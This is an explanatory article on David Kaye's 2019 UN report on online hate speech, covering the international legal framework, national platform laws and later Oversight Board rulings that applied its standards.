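# David Kaye's 2019 United Nations report on online hate speech

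## The law on hate speech and the events that led to the report, 1966 to 2019

David Kaye's report on online hate speech, titled *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (2019), is a 23-page United Nations document on how human rights law applies to hateful content on the internet. Kaye, an American law professor, wrote it as the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression. It is dated 9 October 2019, and Kaye presented it on 21 October to the General Assembly's Third Committee, where governments discuss human rights. *Failure to define the phrase 'hate speech' is silencing human rights defenders*, an account by the Geneva advocacy group ISHR, reports that many delegations responded well before the United States and China began arguing about surveillance in Xinjiang.

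The report binds neither states nor companies. A Special Rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, to follow one subject. The rapporteur writes to governments about alleged violations, visits countries and reports every year, but cannot order anyone to act. Kaye served from 2014 to 2020 and Irene Khan from 2020 to 2026. Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez took over in August 2026, after the Council extended the mandate for three more years, as noted in CGLJ's *Human Rights Council Concludes its 61st Regular Session* (2026). Any authority the report has therefore comes from the law that Kaye interprets in it. That law consists of treaty text that states have accepted and UN experts' interpretations of that text.

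### Articles 19 and 20

The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which had 173 member states according to *Tackling online hate speech through content moderation* (Dias, 2022). Article 19 protects the right to hold opinions, without exception, and the right to seek, receive and pass on information and ideas of every kind, including deeply offensive speech. Governments may limit the second right only under the conditions in Article 19(3), which lawyers call the three-part test. The fullest account of those conditions is *General comment No. 34* (2011), an interpretation by the UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts who monitor the Covenant.

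The first requirement is legality, which means that a restriction must rest on a law that the public can consult and that is precise enough for people to adjust their behaviour to it. The law must also guide the officials who apply it, so that they cannot suppress whatever they dislike. A restriction cannot be based on religious or customary law.

The restriction must also serve a legitimate aim, and the only aims allowed are protecting other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health, and morals. Kaye argues that blasphemy laws fail this test because the Covenant protects believers rather than their beliefs.

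The last condition, necessity with proportionality, is usually the hardest to meet. A government has to show a direct and immediate connection between the words and the threat, and then choose the least intrusive measure that would work. The Human Rights Committee illustrates this with two Canadian cases. A ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect the language of another community, failed the test because that language could be protected without restricting expression. A school district passed when it moved a teacher out of the classroom for publishing material hostile to a religious community, because the move protected children of that faith and the teacher kept a job. The government carries the burden of proof in every case, and the committee does not allow it the "margin of appreciation", the leeway that the European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities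 on the theory that they know local conditions best.

Article 19 permits states to restrict expression, while Article 20(2) requires them to have laws against advocating hatred on grounds of nationality, race or religion, if the advocacy amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". They need not make it a crime, and can comply through civil suits or administrative penalties. The United States ratified the Covenant with a reservation that Article 20 could not require any law restricting speech that its constitution protects, and Belgium and Britain also limited the article's scope, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, points out. Kaye argues that the ban on incitement should also cover hatred based on, for instance, sex, disability or sexual orientation, because human rights law now protects people on many more grounds than nationality, race and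 religion. He bases this reading on how the law has developed, as the wording of Article 20 has not changed since 1966.

The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2011 that any ban a state adopts under Article 20 must still pass the three-part test in Article 19. Otherwise, a government could avoid Article 19 by labelling its critics inciters and claiming a treaty duty to silence them. Article 20 requires states to prohibit incitement, but Article 19 still governs how precisely they draft the ban and how heavy a penalty they attach.

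An older treaty, the 1965 International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination, fits this scheme less easily. Its Article 4 requires states to make it a punishable offence to spread ideas "based on racial superiority or hatred". This goes further than Article 20 of the Covenant, because it requires punishment rather than just prohibition and covers the spreading of an idea whether or not anyone is likely to act on it. States must also outlaw organisations that promote racial discrimination. But they must do all this with "due regard" to other human rights, including freedom of expression, so the article's effect on speech depends a good deal on how those two words are interpreted.

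### The Rabat Plan of Action

Neither treaty defines hatred, advocacy or incitement. In 2011 the UN human rights office, OHCHR, held workshops on the problem in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago. About 45 experts took part in the workshops and a final meeting in Rabat, Morocco, where they adopted the Rabat Plan of Action on 5 October 2012. OHCHR published the plan as an appendix to its *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), dated 11 January 2013. Kaye gives 2013, the year of publication, as the year of adoption. Governments attended the Rabat meeting only as observers, so the plan is expert guidance and no state has ratified it.

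Its definitions come from the Camden Principles, which the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 had prepared a few years earlier. Hatred and hostility mean "intense and irrational emotions of opprobrium, enmity and detestation" towards a group. Advocacy requires an intention to promote such hatred in public. Incitement means statements about a national, racial or religious group that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against its members. Expressing hatred publicly and intentionally is therefore not incitement unless it creates such a risk.

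The plan adds six factors that courts can use in criminal cases to judge how serious the speech is. A court could apply them to this invented post about a fictional minority: "The Velians poisoned our well. Everyone to their street tonight. Make them leave."

| Rabat factor | What a court would ask about the post |
|---|---|
| Context | Have townspeople attacked Velians before? Is the rumour about the well already going round? |
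| Speaker | Is the author a mayor or preacher whom readers tend to follow, or a stranger with no standing among them? |
| Intent | Did the author want readers to drive the Velians out? Carelessness and recklessness are not enough, and a Velian who reposts the message as a warning has no such intent. |
| Content and form | How direct is it? This post names a target, a place and a time, and gives an order. |
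| Extent | Did a dozen people see it in a private chat, or the whole town on a public page? How often did it appear, and could its readers actually get to the street? |
| Likelihood | Was there a reasonable probability that people would act on it, and soon? The attack itself need not have happened. |

A judge can answer the fourth row from the words alone, but needs facts about the town, the author and the audience to answer the others. Faith4Rights (2022), a project on religion and human rights, summarises the test as requiring a statement to meet all six parts before it becomes a crime. UN guidance to its own field staff, which the Carter Center reproduces, interprets the test the same way. On that reading, the post would be just as vile but not criminal if the author had no following or if the Velians had left town years ago.

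The experts designed the factors for courts deciding whether to convict. Kaye also uses them to weigh milder government responses and companies' decisions. Meta's Oversight Board has since used them to review the company's moderation.

### Had the UN bodies converged?

Kaye maintains that the expert bodies for the Covenant and the racism convention now interpret the two treaties in much the same strict way. If so, Article 4 of the racism convention in effect covers only restrictions that Article 19 of the Covenant allows, and governments and companies can consult one consistent body of law. The main evidence is *General recommendation No. 35* (2013) from the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which monitors the racism convention. The recommendation advises states to reserve criminal law for serious cases, proven beyond reasonable doubt, and to apply it according to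 legality, proportionality and necessity. Kaye calls this a sign of "converging interpretations".

A decision by the same committee supports the opposite view. In autumn 2009 the journal *Lettre International* printed an interview with Thilo Sarrazin, a board member of Germany's central bank who had been Berlin's finance senator until that spring. Sarrazin said that many of the city's Arabs and Turks had no productive function outside the fruit and vegetable trade, that Turks were conquering Germany through their birth rate, and that the country should admit only highly qualified immigrants and pay newcomers no welfare. An association of Turkish Berliners filed a criminal complaint on 23 October. Prosecutors closed the case on 16 November because they decided that the interview contributed to a debate of public importance and did not amount to incitement under section 130 of the criminal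 code.

The association complained to the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which ruled in its favour in *TBB-Turkish Union in Berlin/Brandenburg v. Germany*, adopted on 26 February 2013. The majority held that Sarrazin had spread ideas of racial superiority and that some of his remarks contained elements of incitement to discrimination. German prosecutors had asked whether the interview could disturb the public peace. The majority said that Article 4 contains no such condition and that Germany, by concentrating on it, had failed to investigate the matter effectively and so had violated the convention.

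In an *Individual opinion* (2013), Carlos Manuel Vazquez became the first member to dissent in a case before this committee. Vazquez called the interview bigoted but argued that proposing legislation is not incitement, since one person's advocacy has almost no chance of producing the law. Vazquez considered the clause on ideas of superiority dangerous because it requires no link to any harm, and read the "due regard" wording as a limit on it. Vazquez then applied the necessity test much as the Human Rights Committee would, reasoning that prosecution is often not the least intrusive remedy for racism and can backfire, by making a martyr of the speaker or by giving a wide audience to remarks "buried in the middle of a dense, lengthy interview". The dissent cites both *General comment No. 34* and the Rabat Plan, so the strict reading was available to the committee in February 2013, but only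 Vazquez is on record as adopting it.

A Cato Institute essay argues that the case shows the three-part test does not restrain the committee at all. It also cites an earlier decision, from 2006, in which the committee faulted Denmark for not prosecuting the politician Pia Kjærsgaard. She had written that consulting a Danish-Somali association about a ban on female circumcision was like consulting paedophiles about child sex. The essay overstates the German finding a little, since the committee objected to the investigation and did not explicitly say that Sarrazin had to be punished. But the prosecutors had examined the interview and given written reasons. The committee wanted them to consider a different legal question, whether the remarks spread ideas of racial superiority, regardless of any effect on public peace. Article 4 reaches further than Article 20 on this point.

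The Cato essay correctly notes that the Sarrazin decision came after the Rabat Plan, but it does not mention that *General recommendation No. 35* followed in August 2013, six months after the decision. The committee therefore could not have ignored that advice when it decided the case. One could fairly read the recommendation as a correction, since it takes up much of the dissent's approach. It lists contextual factors close to Rabat's. Under it, states should consider the speaker's intention and the imminent risk of harm, and controversial opinions in political debate are legitimate so long as they do not incite.

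The correction is only partial, though. The committee reserves criminal law for serious cases, but in the next paragraph it recommends that states punish anyone who spreads ideas "based on racial or ethnic superiority or hatred", whatever the medium. Kaye discusses another item on the same list, on insults and ridicule, and shows that it applies only to speech that clearly amounts to incitement. The item on superiority has no such limit, and Kaye doesn't discuss it or the Sarrazin case. The committee does say that intention and risk bear on every offence on the list, which gives some support to the view that the UN bodies had converged. Still, a prosecutor could quote the recommendation to justify either bringing or dropping charges in a case like Sarrazin's. The UN bodies had converged on the principles by 2019, but Kaye mostly assumes, rather than shows, that they would decide a hard case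 the same way.

### What prompted the report

Several events between 2017 and 2019 made these questions urgent. The most serious was in Myanmar, where the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country in 2017 after a long campaign of hatred that ran partly on Facebook. Kaye cites Facebook's failure to deal with incitement against the Rohingya as an example of what ungoverned online hate can lead to. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity*, an investigation of Facebook's role, does not classify individual posts itself but reports that, based on the findings of international human rights bodies, many of the posts it quotes would meet the threshold of Article 20. The treaties rely on the state to prohibit incitement, but in Myanmar, as Dias notes, state actors were spreading it themselves, which left Facebook as the only party in a position to stop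 it.

Germany raised the opposite concern, that a state could act through the platforms. Its Network Enforcement Act of 2017 threatened social media companies with heavy fines unless they removed speech that broke listed provisions of the criminal code, including Section 130. Companies had 24 hours to remove posts they judged manifestly illegal, whereas Berlin's prosecutors had needed more than three weeks to decide that Sarrazin's interview did not violate Section 130. Kaye accepted the law as a good-faith effort but thought its key terms were too vague.

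The UN's own Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech, published in 2019, made the terminology less clear. It defined hate speech as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses "pejorative or discriminatory language" about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or any other "identity factor". The definition requires no advocacy, intent or risk of harm, so a rude joke about a nationality would meet it. Kaye thought it could serve as a basis for education and public condemnation but was too vague to support a legal ban, and he insisted that any state restricting this milder kind of speech must pass the full three-part test. UN guidance of 2020 partly cleared up the confusion by sorting hate speech into three levels: lawful speech that calls for other responses, speech that states may restrict if they meet the test, and incitement, which they must prohibit.

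Kaye had already addressed the role of companies in two 2018 reports, one on content moderation and one on artificial intelligence, which provided much of the basis for the 2019 report. In the first, he proposed human rights law as the standard for platforms' own rules, criticised how little those rules revealed about intent and result, and set out the companies' responsibility to remedy harm. The 2019 report relies on the second to argue that automated systems are bad at judging context, which five of the six Rabat factors require.

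The Covenant binds states but not companies such as Facebook. Kaye therefore applies the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under these principles, a company should avoid infringing people's rights and address harm it is involved in, whatever the national law where it operates. It should regularly check how its products affect human rights, prevent or reduce the damage, account publicly for what it has done, and offer a remedy to those it has harmed. The principles are not binding, and no court enforces them as such.

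They also leave open whose rights a platform should put first. The Cato Institute observes that a company could treat Article 20 as giving everyone a right to live free of incitement, and "respect" that right by deleting very broadly. Kaye responds by applying the three-part test to companies too, so that a platform has to justify its limits on speech much as a government would. In October 2019 he found that companies were handling hate speech "almost entirely without reference to the human rights implications of their products".

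## What the report asked of governments and companies in October 2019

### Hateful speech short of incitement

Much hateful speech online falls short of incitement. Governments that want to restrict it must still pass the three-part test, and Kaye adds in paragraph 20 that a harsher penalty needs a stronger justification. The legitimate aim will usually be to protect other people's rights, such as privacy or freedom from discrimination, and sometimes to protect public order. Paragraphs 21 to 24 apply the test to four kinds of speech, with quite different results.

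Governments may not ban blasphemy. Kaye argues that the Covenant protects believers, not their beliefs, and that blasphemy laws endanger debate about religion and help governments favour one faith over others. If a blasphemous statement also incites hatred against believers, a state can punish the incitement, and Kaye remarks in a footnote that the blasphemy is then "beside the point".

Kaye treats denial of the Holocaust and other atrocities in nearly the same way. The UN Human Rights Committee considers laws that penalise opinions about historical facts incompatible with Article 19. Kaye leaves some room for punishment, since paragraph 22 rules it out only "without further evaluation" under the Rabat factors. A prosecutor would have to show that the speaker was inciting hatred before that particular audience, not just that the statement was false. Kaye acknowledges in paragraph 26 that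 the European Court of Human Rights has been more lenient towards governments that criminalise blasphemy or genocide denial, but he holds that regional norms cannot excuse a departure from global ones. This is a demanding standard for Germany, where section 130 of the criminal code also makes Holocaust denial a crime.

Abuse aimed at one person is easier to restrict. Suppose someone sends daily messages to a shopkeeper from the fictional Velian minority, calling her vermin but not urging anybody else to act. Under paragraph 23, a government may step in to protect her rights or public order. Kaye's only example is hate-crime law, which increases the penalty for a physical attack when hatred motivated it. He doesn't say what penalty would be proportionate for the messages alone.

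A public post saying that Velians are lazy and dishonest is a declaration of prejudice. Kaye writes in paragraph 24 that such speech is often not serious enough for any restriction, and that neither the Covenant nor the racism convention would support a ban. The Sarrazin decision is hard to reconcile with the second claim. Kaye still expects governments to respond in other ways, by condemning the prejudice, training officials, and paying for education and community projects. Here he relies on resolution 16/18, which the Human Rights Council adopted in 2011 to combat religious intolerance.

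### A hypothetical law on platforms

Kaye's main rule for governments, in paragraphs 29 and 57, is that they must not use laws or threats to make companies remove speech that governments could not lawfully ban themselves. For example, a minister who has no right to outlaw a cartoon of a prophet may not hint at new regulation to get Facebook to delete it. Without this rule, a government could avoid Article 19 altogether, since a platform can delete a post under its own terms of use without going to court. Kaye adds that penalties for hate speech should be no higher online than offline.

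He then applies the three-part test to the law of a hypothetical state that wants to hold platforms liable for failing to act against hate speech. In *New U.N. Report on Online Hate Speech*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2019) pointed out that this example was hardly hypothetical, because regulators all over the world were considering such laws.

To meet the requirement of legality, a law on online hate speech would have to define hate speech and the factors for recognising it. If the law penalised platforms for leaving up incitement, it should use the Rabat Plan's definitions, and if it also covered other speech, it would have to specify what was unlawful. If the law was vague, officials could enforce it however they liked, and companies could use it to suppress lawful posts.

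Kaye's main example is Germany's Network Enforcement Act, formally the *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (Bundestag, 2017). It applies to networks with at least two million registered users in Germany and lists some twenty offences by section number. Companies must remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours and generally have seven days to remove other unlawful content. They can take longer if the content's legality depends on disputed facts, or if they refer the case to a recognised self-regulation body. The act sets fines of up to 5 million euros, which ARTICLE 19 (2017) warned could rise tenfold.

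In paragraph 32, Kaye complains that section 130, one of the listed offences, evidently does not define "incite" or "hatred". His own footnote weakens this complaint by citing a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (2008), on the meaning of inciting hatred under that section. German judges had therefore supplied at least part of what the code left out, as judges commonly do. The better objection is that content moderators have to apply these precedents, often within a day. Platforms made a similar complaint to the officials behind the French government's *Creating a French framework to make social media platforms more accountable* (2019), saying that to decide whether a post was manifestly unlawful, they had to consider what legislators intended, which cases prosecutors pursue, and how national and international courts had ruled.

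Under paragraph 33 of Kaye's report, a government should impose liability only when an independent court has ordered it, and the platform or the user should be able to appeal. Kaye notes that few states have involved their courts, but he doesn't mention that Germany had done so to some extent. Section 4(5) of its act requires an authority to get a court ruling that a post is unlawful before basing a fine on the platform's failure to remove it. But the court can rule without a hearing, nobody can contest the ruling, and the act provides for a statement from the platform but not from the post's author. Deleting a lawful post carries no fine under the act and doesn't trigger this court procedure, so a company unsure about a post has good reason to delete it.

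Kaye objects to very short deadlines and upload filters on grounds of necessity and proportionality. He would rather governments require transparency, enforce existing law through the courts, and invest in education. He also has some praise for Indian states that set up "social media labs" to monitor hate speech and hotlines for reporting WhatsApp messages to the police. These are odd models for a free-speech expert to pick, though he says they would need careful development.

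The last condition is that a restriction must serve a legitimate aim. Kaye rules out laws against stirring up "hatred against the regime" or "subversion of State power", and says that bans on inciting "religious discord" are so broad that they typically serve illegitimate purposes. His treatment of blasphemy suggests an objection to the German act that he does not raise. The act's list of offences includes section 166 of the criminal code, which punishes reviling a religion in a way that could disturb the public peace. Section 166 can cover speech well short of incitement, so Germany was in effect asking platforms to delete some posts that, on Kaye's reading, no state may ban.

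### The French alternative

Kaye preferred the French officials' proposal. In *Social network regulation taskforce presents its report*, Blocman (2019) traces their taskforce to President Emmanuel Macron and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The officials worked with Facebook in Paris, Dublin and Barcelona. The company received them warmly but showed them nothing truly confidential. They concluded that punishing platforms for individual posts could lead them to delete too much, and that the state should also supervise how platforms moderate.

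The proposal was modelled on banking supervision, where supervisors check that a bank has the preventive controls the rules require rather than punish it every time a criminal moves money through it. An independent regulator would check that a large social network disclosed how it ranks and moderates posts, and that it devoted enough resources to protecting users. The regulator could demand access to algorithms and impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, a figure that the officials took from European data protection law without studying it further. It would have no power over individual posts, and the courts would still decide whether those were legal.

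In paragraph 38, Kaye says that the French approach "deserves further development and consideration". He discusses the role of the courts and outside oversight of company policies, but not the regulator, the fines or the "duty of care" that platforms would owe their users. The French text describes that duty only loosely, as a responsibility to users for abuse by other members and for outsiders' attempts to manipulate the platform. A law worded that way would have trouble passing Kaye's own legality test. ARTICLE 19 (2019) also welcomed the plan, but warned the government not to let it entrench private censorship, mandatory filters or unreasonable deadlines.

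In paragraph 57, Kaye recommends that governments define prohibited speech strictly, adopt the Rabat Plan's interpretations and keep criminal law for the gravest cases. They should check both old and new hate speech laws against the three-part test, with public participation, and revise their rules on platform liability to match. People harmed by incitement should be able to go to an independent court. Governments should also use education and similar measures to reduce the perceived need for bans, and take part in international forums to learn from one another. The only new duty he specifically asks them to impose on companies is disclosure. Laws should require companies to explain publicly how they define hate speech and enforce their rules, and to keep databases of the action they take.

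### What companies should do

Kaye asked companies to assess how a product could affect people's rights while they were still developing it, to consult the groups most likely to be harmed, and to repeat the process as the product changed. In paragraph 44 he doubted that any major internet company had reviewed its products this way for hate speech, and said that none had published such a review. He cited an assessment of Facebook's impact in Myanmar, but it dated from October 2018, more than a year after the army began driving out the Rohingya.

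Kaye found the companies' written rules hard to understand. The Chinese messaging app WeChat banned anything that was "in our reasonable opinion" hateful, profane "or otherwise objectionable". YouTube, Facebook and Twitter had much more detailed policies but did not explain what they meant by promoting hatred or targeting a group. Paragraph 47 of the report lists four questions that a company's rules should answer.

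Kaye recommends that companies' hate speech rules protect the broadest possible list of groups. He says companies should also leave people free to express pride in their own group, especially if it has suffered discrimination. White supremacy may still count as hateful, even though its followers present it as group identity.

Kaye also asks companies to explain what makes hate speech a violation. He wants them to base the explanation on the rights of others, including life, privacy, voting and other users' freedom of expression. He argues that companies are in no position to judge threats to national security or public order, and should restrict speech on those grounds only under a lawful order from a state. Douek takes this to mean that companies should restrict hate speech only where it interferes with other people's rights. That still leaves them considerable scope to act, because a stream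 of insults can interfere with people's freedom to speak by driving them off a platform.

The third question is which content companies restrict. The report asked companies to say how they treat the incitement covered by Article 20 and by Article 4 of the racism convention, and what else they prohibit. It also asked them to publish examples of real decisions, which would work like case law. A user would learn more from reading why a platform removed one joke about a nationality and kept another than from reading a longer definition.

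Finally, the rules should say who is exempt. Journalists and others who report on hate speech should be exempt because they are not advocating it. Politicians should follow the same rules as everyone else. A company may make an exception when a post deserves protection as political speech, but it should consider that incitement is "almost certainly more harmful" when it comes from a leader. This issue was controversial in October 2019, and Kaye does not settle the hardest cases, in which a leader's post is both valuable political speech and unusually dangerous.

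When a post does break the rules, Kaye wants companies to judge it in context, with the Rabat factors as a guide and with people involved in the decision. They have more options than a court does. Paragraph 51 lists many measures besides deletion:

- On a post, a company can add a warning or a label showing its origin, hide it during a review, block it in certain places, stop recommending it or make it harder to share.
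- On an account, it can cut off advertising income, display a rating that shows the person's use of prohibited content, or suspend the user or the organisation behind the post.
- More generally, it can give people better tools for blocking others, disrupt bots and coordinated mobs, and promote opposing messages.

To choose among these, Kaye borrows three steps from the American law professor Evelyn Aswad. Aswad (2018), in *The Future of Freedom of Expression Online*, compared Twitter's hate speech rules with Article 19 and concluded that companies could and should base their rules on Article 19. Suppose that a user keeps replying to Velians with insults. The company would first ask whether it could protect the Velians without interfering with the speech, perhaps by improving its blocking tools. If not, it would look for the least intrusive measure that would protect them, such as showing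 the replies to fewer people. Finally, it would have to check and show that the measure achieved its goal.

That last step is demanding because it requires evidence about how users behave after the company has acted. Kaye also wants companies to justify their choice publicly whenever an affected user (the speaker, the alleged victim or someone who only saw the post) asks. He does not discuss how many such requests Facebook, which had about two billion users at the time, could answer.

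The final stage, in paragraphs 53 to 55, is remedy. Users need an effective way to report hate speech, with safeguards against people who file false reports to harass others. They also need a clear appeal process in which the company publishes its reasons. Penalties should increase with the seriousness of the violation and with repeat offences, and users should get a warning and a chance to withdraw a post. Suspended users might have to apologise to the people they harmed before they can return. After the most serious failures, the company should assess the damage and change its policies. Kaye also mentions financial compensation, a right of correction and a right of reply as ideas that companies may draw on, but he doesn't say when a platform itself would have to pay, which was an important omission for the Rohingya.

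Paragraph 58 summarises these points in six recommendations. Companies should publish regular human rights assessments, tie their hate speech rules directly to human rights law, and give reasons for their definition of hate speech and keep it consistent across countries. Enforcement should take account of context and harm, and people should be involved wherever companies use automation. The communities most affected should help interpret the context and choose the tools. Where appropriate, companies should use alternatives to removing posts and banning accounts.

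### The banned slur

In paragraph 58(b), Kaye recommends that companies tie their rules directly to human rights law. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 48, where he accepts that a company's rules may differ from international standards if the company explains the difference in advance. His example is a company that bans a derogatory word for a national, racial or religious group. He writes that the word on its own "would not be subject to restriction under human rights law", yet the company may ban it if it explains its decision "in accordance with human rights law". It is not obvious how a company could use human rights law to justify a ban that the same law would not allow.

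Paragraph 58(b) most plausibly means that companies must use the same test as governments but may reach a different result. Deleting a post is much milder than prosecuting its author, so a weaker reason may be enough to make it proportionate. On this reading, the paragraph governs how a company justifies its rules but leaves it considerable freedom over what they prohibit. Kaye doesn't say this outright, and a company that wanted to ban many words could take advantage of the omission.

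The Oversight Board's *Armenians in Azerbaijan* ruling of January 2021 shows how much the result can depend on who applies the test. During the war over Nagorno-Karabakh in November 2020, a Facebook user posted photographs of churches in Baku and called Azerbaijanis "taziks", a Russian word for wash bowls that plays on an ethnic slur. The post received more than 45,000 views, and Facebook removed it.

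The Board cited paragraph 48 in saying that a government ban on slurs would raise concerns but a platform could ban them. It relied on a passage from Kaye's 2018 report on content moderation. There, Kaye accepted that the scale of the problem may lead companies to restrict hateful speech that has no clear link to harm, if they can show that the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

The majority found the removal proportionate because of the war, and said that a label or warning screen would not have protected people as well. It cited no evidence for that comparison, though Aswad's third step calls for it. A minority applied the same test and disagreed. They thought the risk of violence was too remote and wanted Facebook to consider a warning screen, reduced circulation or opposing messages, because deletion also removed the user's comments on the destruction of churches, a matter of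 public concern. In a later ruling, the Oversight Board justified such bans by the cumulative harm of hateful posts, even if no single post incites direct and imminent violence or discrimination. A government could hardly use that argument to convict someone for a single post.

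## How companies, lawmakers and critics have treated its standards since 2019

Facebook referred to Article 19 of the Covenant in a post on free expression in August 2018, more than a year before Kaye's report appeared. On 12 September 2019, four weeks before the date on the report, the company named voice, authenticity, safety, privacy and dignity as the values behind its rules. Voice, meaning freedom of expression, ranked first, and Facebook would limit it only to serve one of the other four. Later that month the company added that it took account of international human rights standards when it weighed a post's public interest against the risk of harm. Susan Benesch, who founded a research group on speech that inspires violence, was only partly reassured. In *But Facebook’s Not a Country* (2020), she points out that a company can take such standards into account without making them central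 to its decisions, and that Facebook still judged both harm and public interest by itself.

The 2019 report came too late to have prompted these statements. Douek (2021), in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation*, credits Kaye's 2018 report with making the first comprehensive case for basing platforms' rules on human rights law. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, went further in 2021 with a corporate human rights policy that committed it to the Guiding Principles and the Covenant.

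Meta's Oversight Board has made the most visible use of the 2019 report. The Board can overrule Meta on a particular post, and it can make wider recommendations that Meta must answer but need not follow. It lists the report among its sources in hate speech cases, and it repeatedly relies on one sentence in paragraph 41 when it applies the three-part test to Meta. In that sentence, Kaye says that companies lack the obligations of governments but have enough influence that they should ask the same kind of questions about their users' freedom of expression.

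### The Knin cartoon

In its *Knin cartoon* ruling of June 2022, the Oversight Board applied the Rabat factors to a video. It cited the Rabat Plan itself for the factors, not Kaye's report.

In December 2021, a Facebook page with over 50,000 followers posted a two-minute version of Disney's *The Pied Piper* with a new Croatian voiceover. The new version moved the story from Hamelin to Knin, where rats who wanted a "pure rat country" persecuted the townspeople until a piper from the village of Čavoglave led the rats into a tractor, which vanished. Croatian viewers could easily understand the references. Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state until Croatian forces took it in Operation Storm in 1995, and some Serbs fled on tractors. A band whose singer comes from Čavoglave has an anti-Serb song named after the village.

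Users reported the video 397 times. Croatian-speaking moderators reviewed it about 40 times and always left it up, apparently because it never mentioned Serbs by name. After the Board took the case, Meta removed the video for violating the spirit of its hate speech policy, and later decided it had also violated the letter.

The Oversight Board agreed that the video broke Meta's rules and then asked whether human rights law allowed its removal. It found that neither the policy nor the guidance for moderators was clear enough to meet the legality requirement. A criminal law that unclear would fail the three-part test at this first step, but the Board only recommended clearer wording and went on to the Rabat factors.

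The context counted against the video because Croatia had fought an ethnic war within living memory and physical violence against Serbs was increasing. The Board also stated that the video was intended to incite ethnic hatred. It seems to have inferred this from the video and the page, since the only administrator who replied claimed to be only a business associate. Experts had told the Board that Croatia's parliament and public had earlier debated the site behind the cartoon in connection with satire, but the Board did not discuss whether this video might be satire.

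The video's content compared an ethnic group to vermin and celebrated its expulsion, and the Board thought the cartoon form especially harmful because it is so engaging. The extent was considerable, with more than 380,000 views and 540 shares. The Board did not list the speaker among its main factors, but it noted that the page was known for anti-Serb sentiment and that its popularity had probably enlarged the audience.

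The likelihood of harm weighed against removal, since the Board did not believe that the video would result in imminent harm, which it said Article 20 requires. A criminal court that followed the Rabat Plan would have had to acquit. The Board still required removal because, it reasoned, a company may apply a less strict standard than a state that imposes penalties, and so may delete posts that encourage violence "in a less immediate way". It thus used the factors to judge how serious the post was, not as conditions that all had to be met.

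The Board added that labels, warning screens or reduced circulation would not have protected people against the cumulative effects of such content. It had used nearly the same sentence in an earlier case about blackface, and did so again in 2025. In the Knin ruling, the Board cites the blackface case to support this claim but cites no evidence about how users respond to labels.

### Gender and the Rabat factors

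A year later, in *Violence against women* (2023), the Oversight Board reached the opposite result because it found that harm was not imminent. The case concerned two Instagram posts by a user in Sweden. One contained a woman's account of a violent relationship, with a helpline number and a caption saying that men murder, rape and abuse women "all the time, every day". In the other, a woman called herself a man-hater, explained that she did not hate all men, and compared fear of men to fear of snakes, most of which are harmless. Meta removed both as hate speech against men. It restored the first after the Board took up the case but defended its removal of the second.

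Because Article 20 covers national, racial and religious hatred but not hatred based on sex, the Oversight Board applied the Rabat factors by analogy. Kaye had argued in 2019 for extending the ban on incitement to other grounds, but the Board relied for this step on a 2022 joint declaration by UN and regional experts on freedom of expression. It cited Kaye's report on other points: the usual sentence from paragraph 41, paragraph 51 on considering responses short of deletion, and paragraph 58(d) on judging context and harm. The Board said it had considered all six factors, though it did not discuss them one by one, and concluded that removal was unnecessary because the posts posed no risk of imminent harm.

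The Knin video had posed no such risk either. The Board treated the cases differently because of how it viewed the speech. It thought that the Swedish posts condemned violence and that the Knin cartoon celebrated it, and it considered cumulative harm only in the Knin case. That distinction is sensible, but it comes from the Board's judgement about content and context. The Board used the requirement of imminence to protect speech it valued and set the requirement aside when it found the speech hateful.

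### Does human rights law constrain a company?

Douek thinks that in most hard cases, consulting human rights law would not lead a platform's lawyer to adopt a different policy. Rights conflict with one another, platforms differ in purpose and technical capacity, and several answers usually count as respecting rights. A company can therefore carry on much as before and gain unearned legitimacy. As an example, Douek cites four human rights assessments that Facebook had released about its effects in developing countries. Together they were shorter and less thorough than the civil rights audit the company had commissioned for the United States, and Facebook responded mainly by promising more staff and better language support.

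Douek's test case is Holocaust denial, on which the law looks unusually clear. In 1996, the UN Human Rights Committee found in *Faurisson v. France* that France had not violated Article 19 by convicting an academic who denied the Holocaust, but in 2011 the committee rejected such laws in General comment No. 34. Douek grants that a company could explain the difference as a development in the law. Facebook could then have defended its longstanding refusal to ban Holocaust denial by citing the general comment, as Aswad suggested. Instead, it gave in to public pressure and banned such posts in October 2020. Twitter followed within days, and YouTube had already banned them in 2019.

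It is hard to say whether these bans were wrong under the Covenant. A state should not use criminal law to enforce an official version of history, but a platform that deletes a post does not imprison anyone or stop historians from publishing. Kaye's report doesn't resolve the question, because paragraph 48 allows companies to depart from international standards if they explain why in advance. Facebook could have cited the report to support its policy before October 2020 and, with a suitable explanation, the opposite policy afterwards.

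Douek quotes Kaye's reply to the charge of vagueness, which is that companies can draw on ample case law, including rulings by the European and Inter-American human rights courts. This case law helps with many questions but not with Holocaust denial, because the European Court of Human Rights upheld a German politician's conviction for it in 2019, and Kaye's report does not accept such leniency towards governments.

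The Swedish case is a better reply, since human rights law changed the answer for some members of the Oversight Board. They thought the man-hater video broke Meta's rules but would still have kept it online, because international standards did not justify removing speech that posed no likely and imminent harm. Applying human rights law also made them give reasons in public, which Douek considers valuable whatever the result. But she complains that constitutional courts in many countries already use much the same steps as the three-part test, so a company deserves no special credit for following them.

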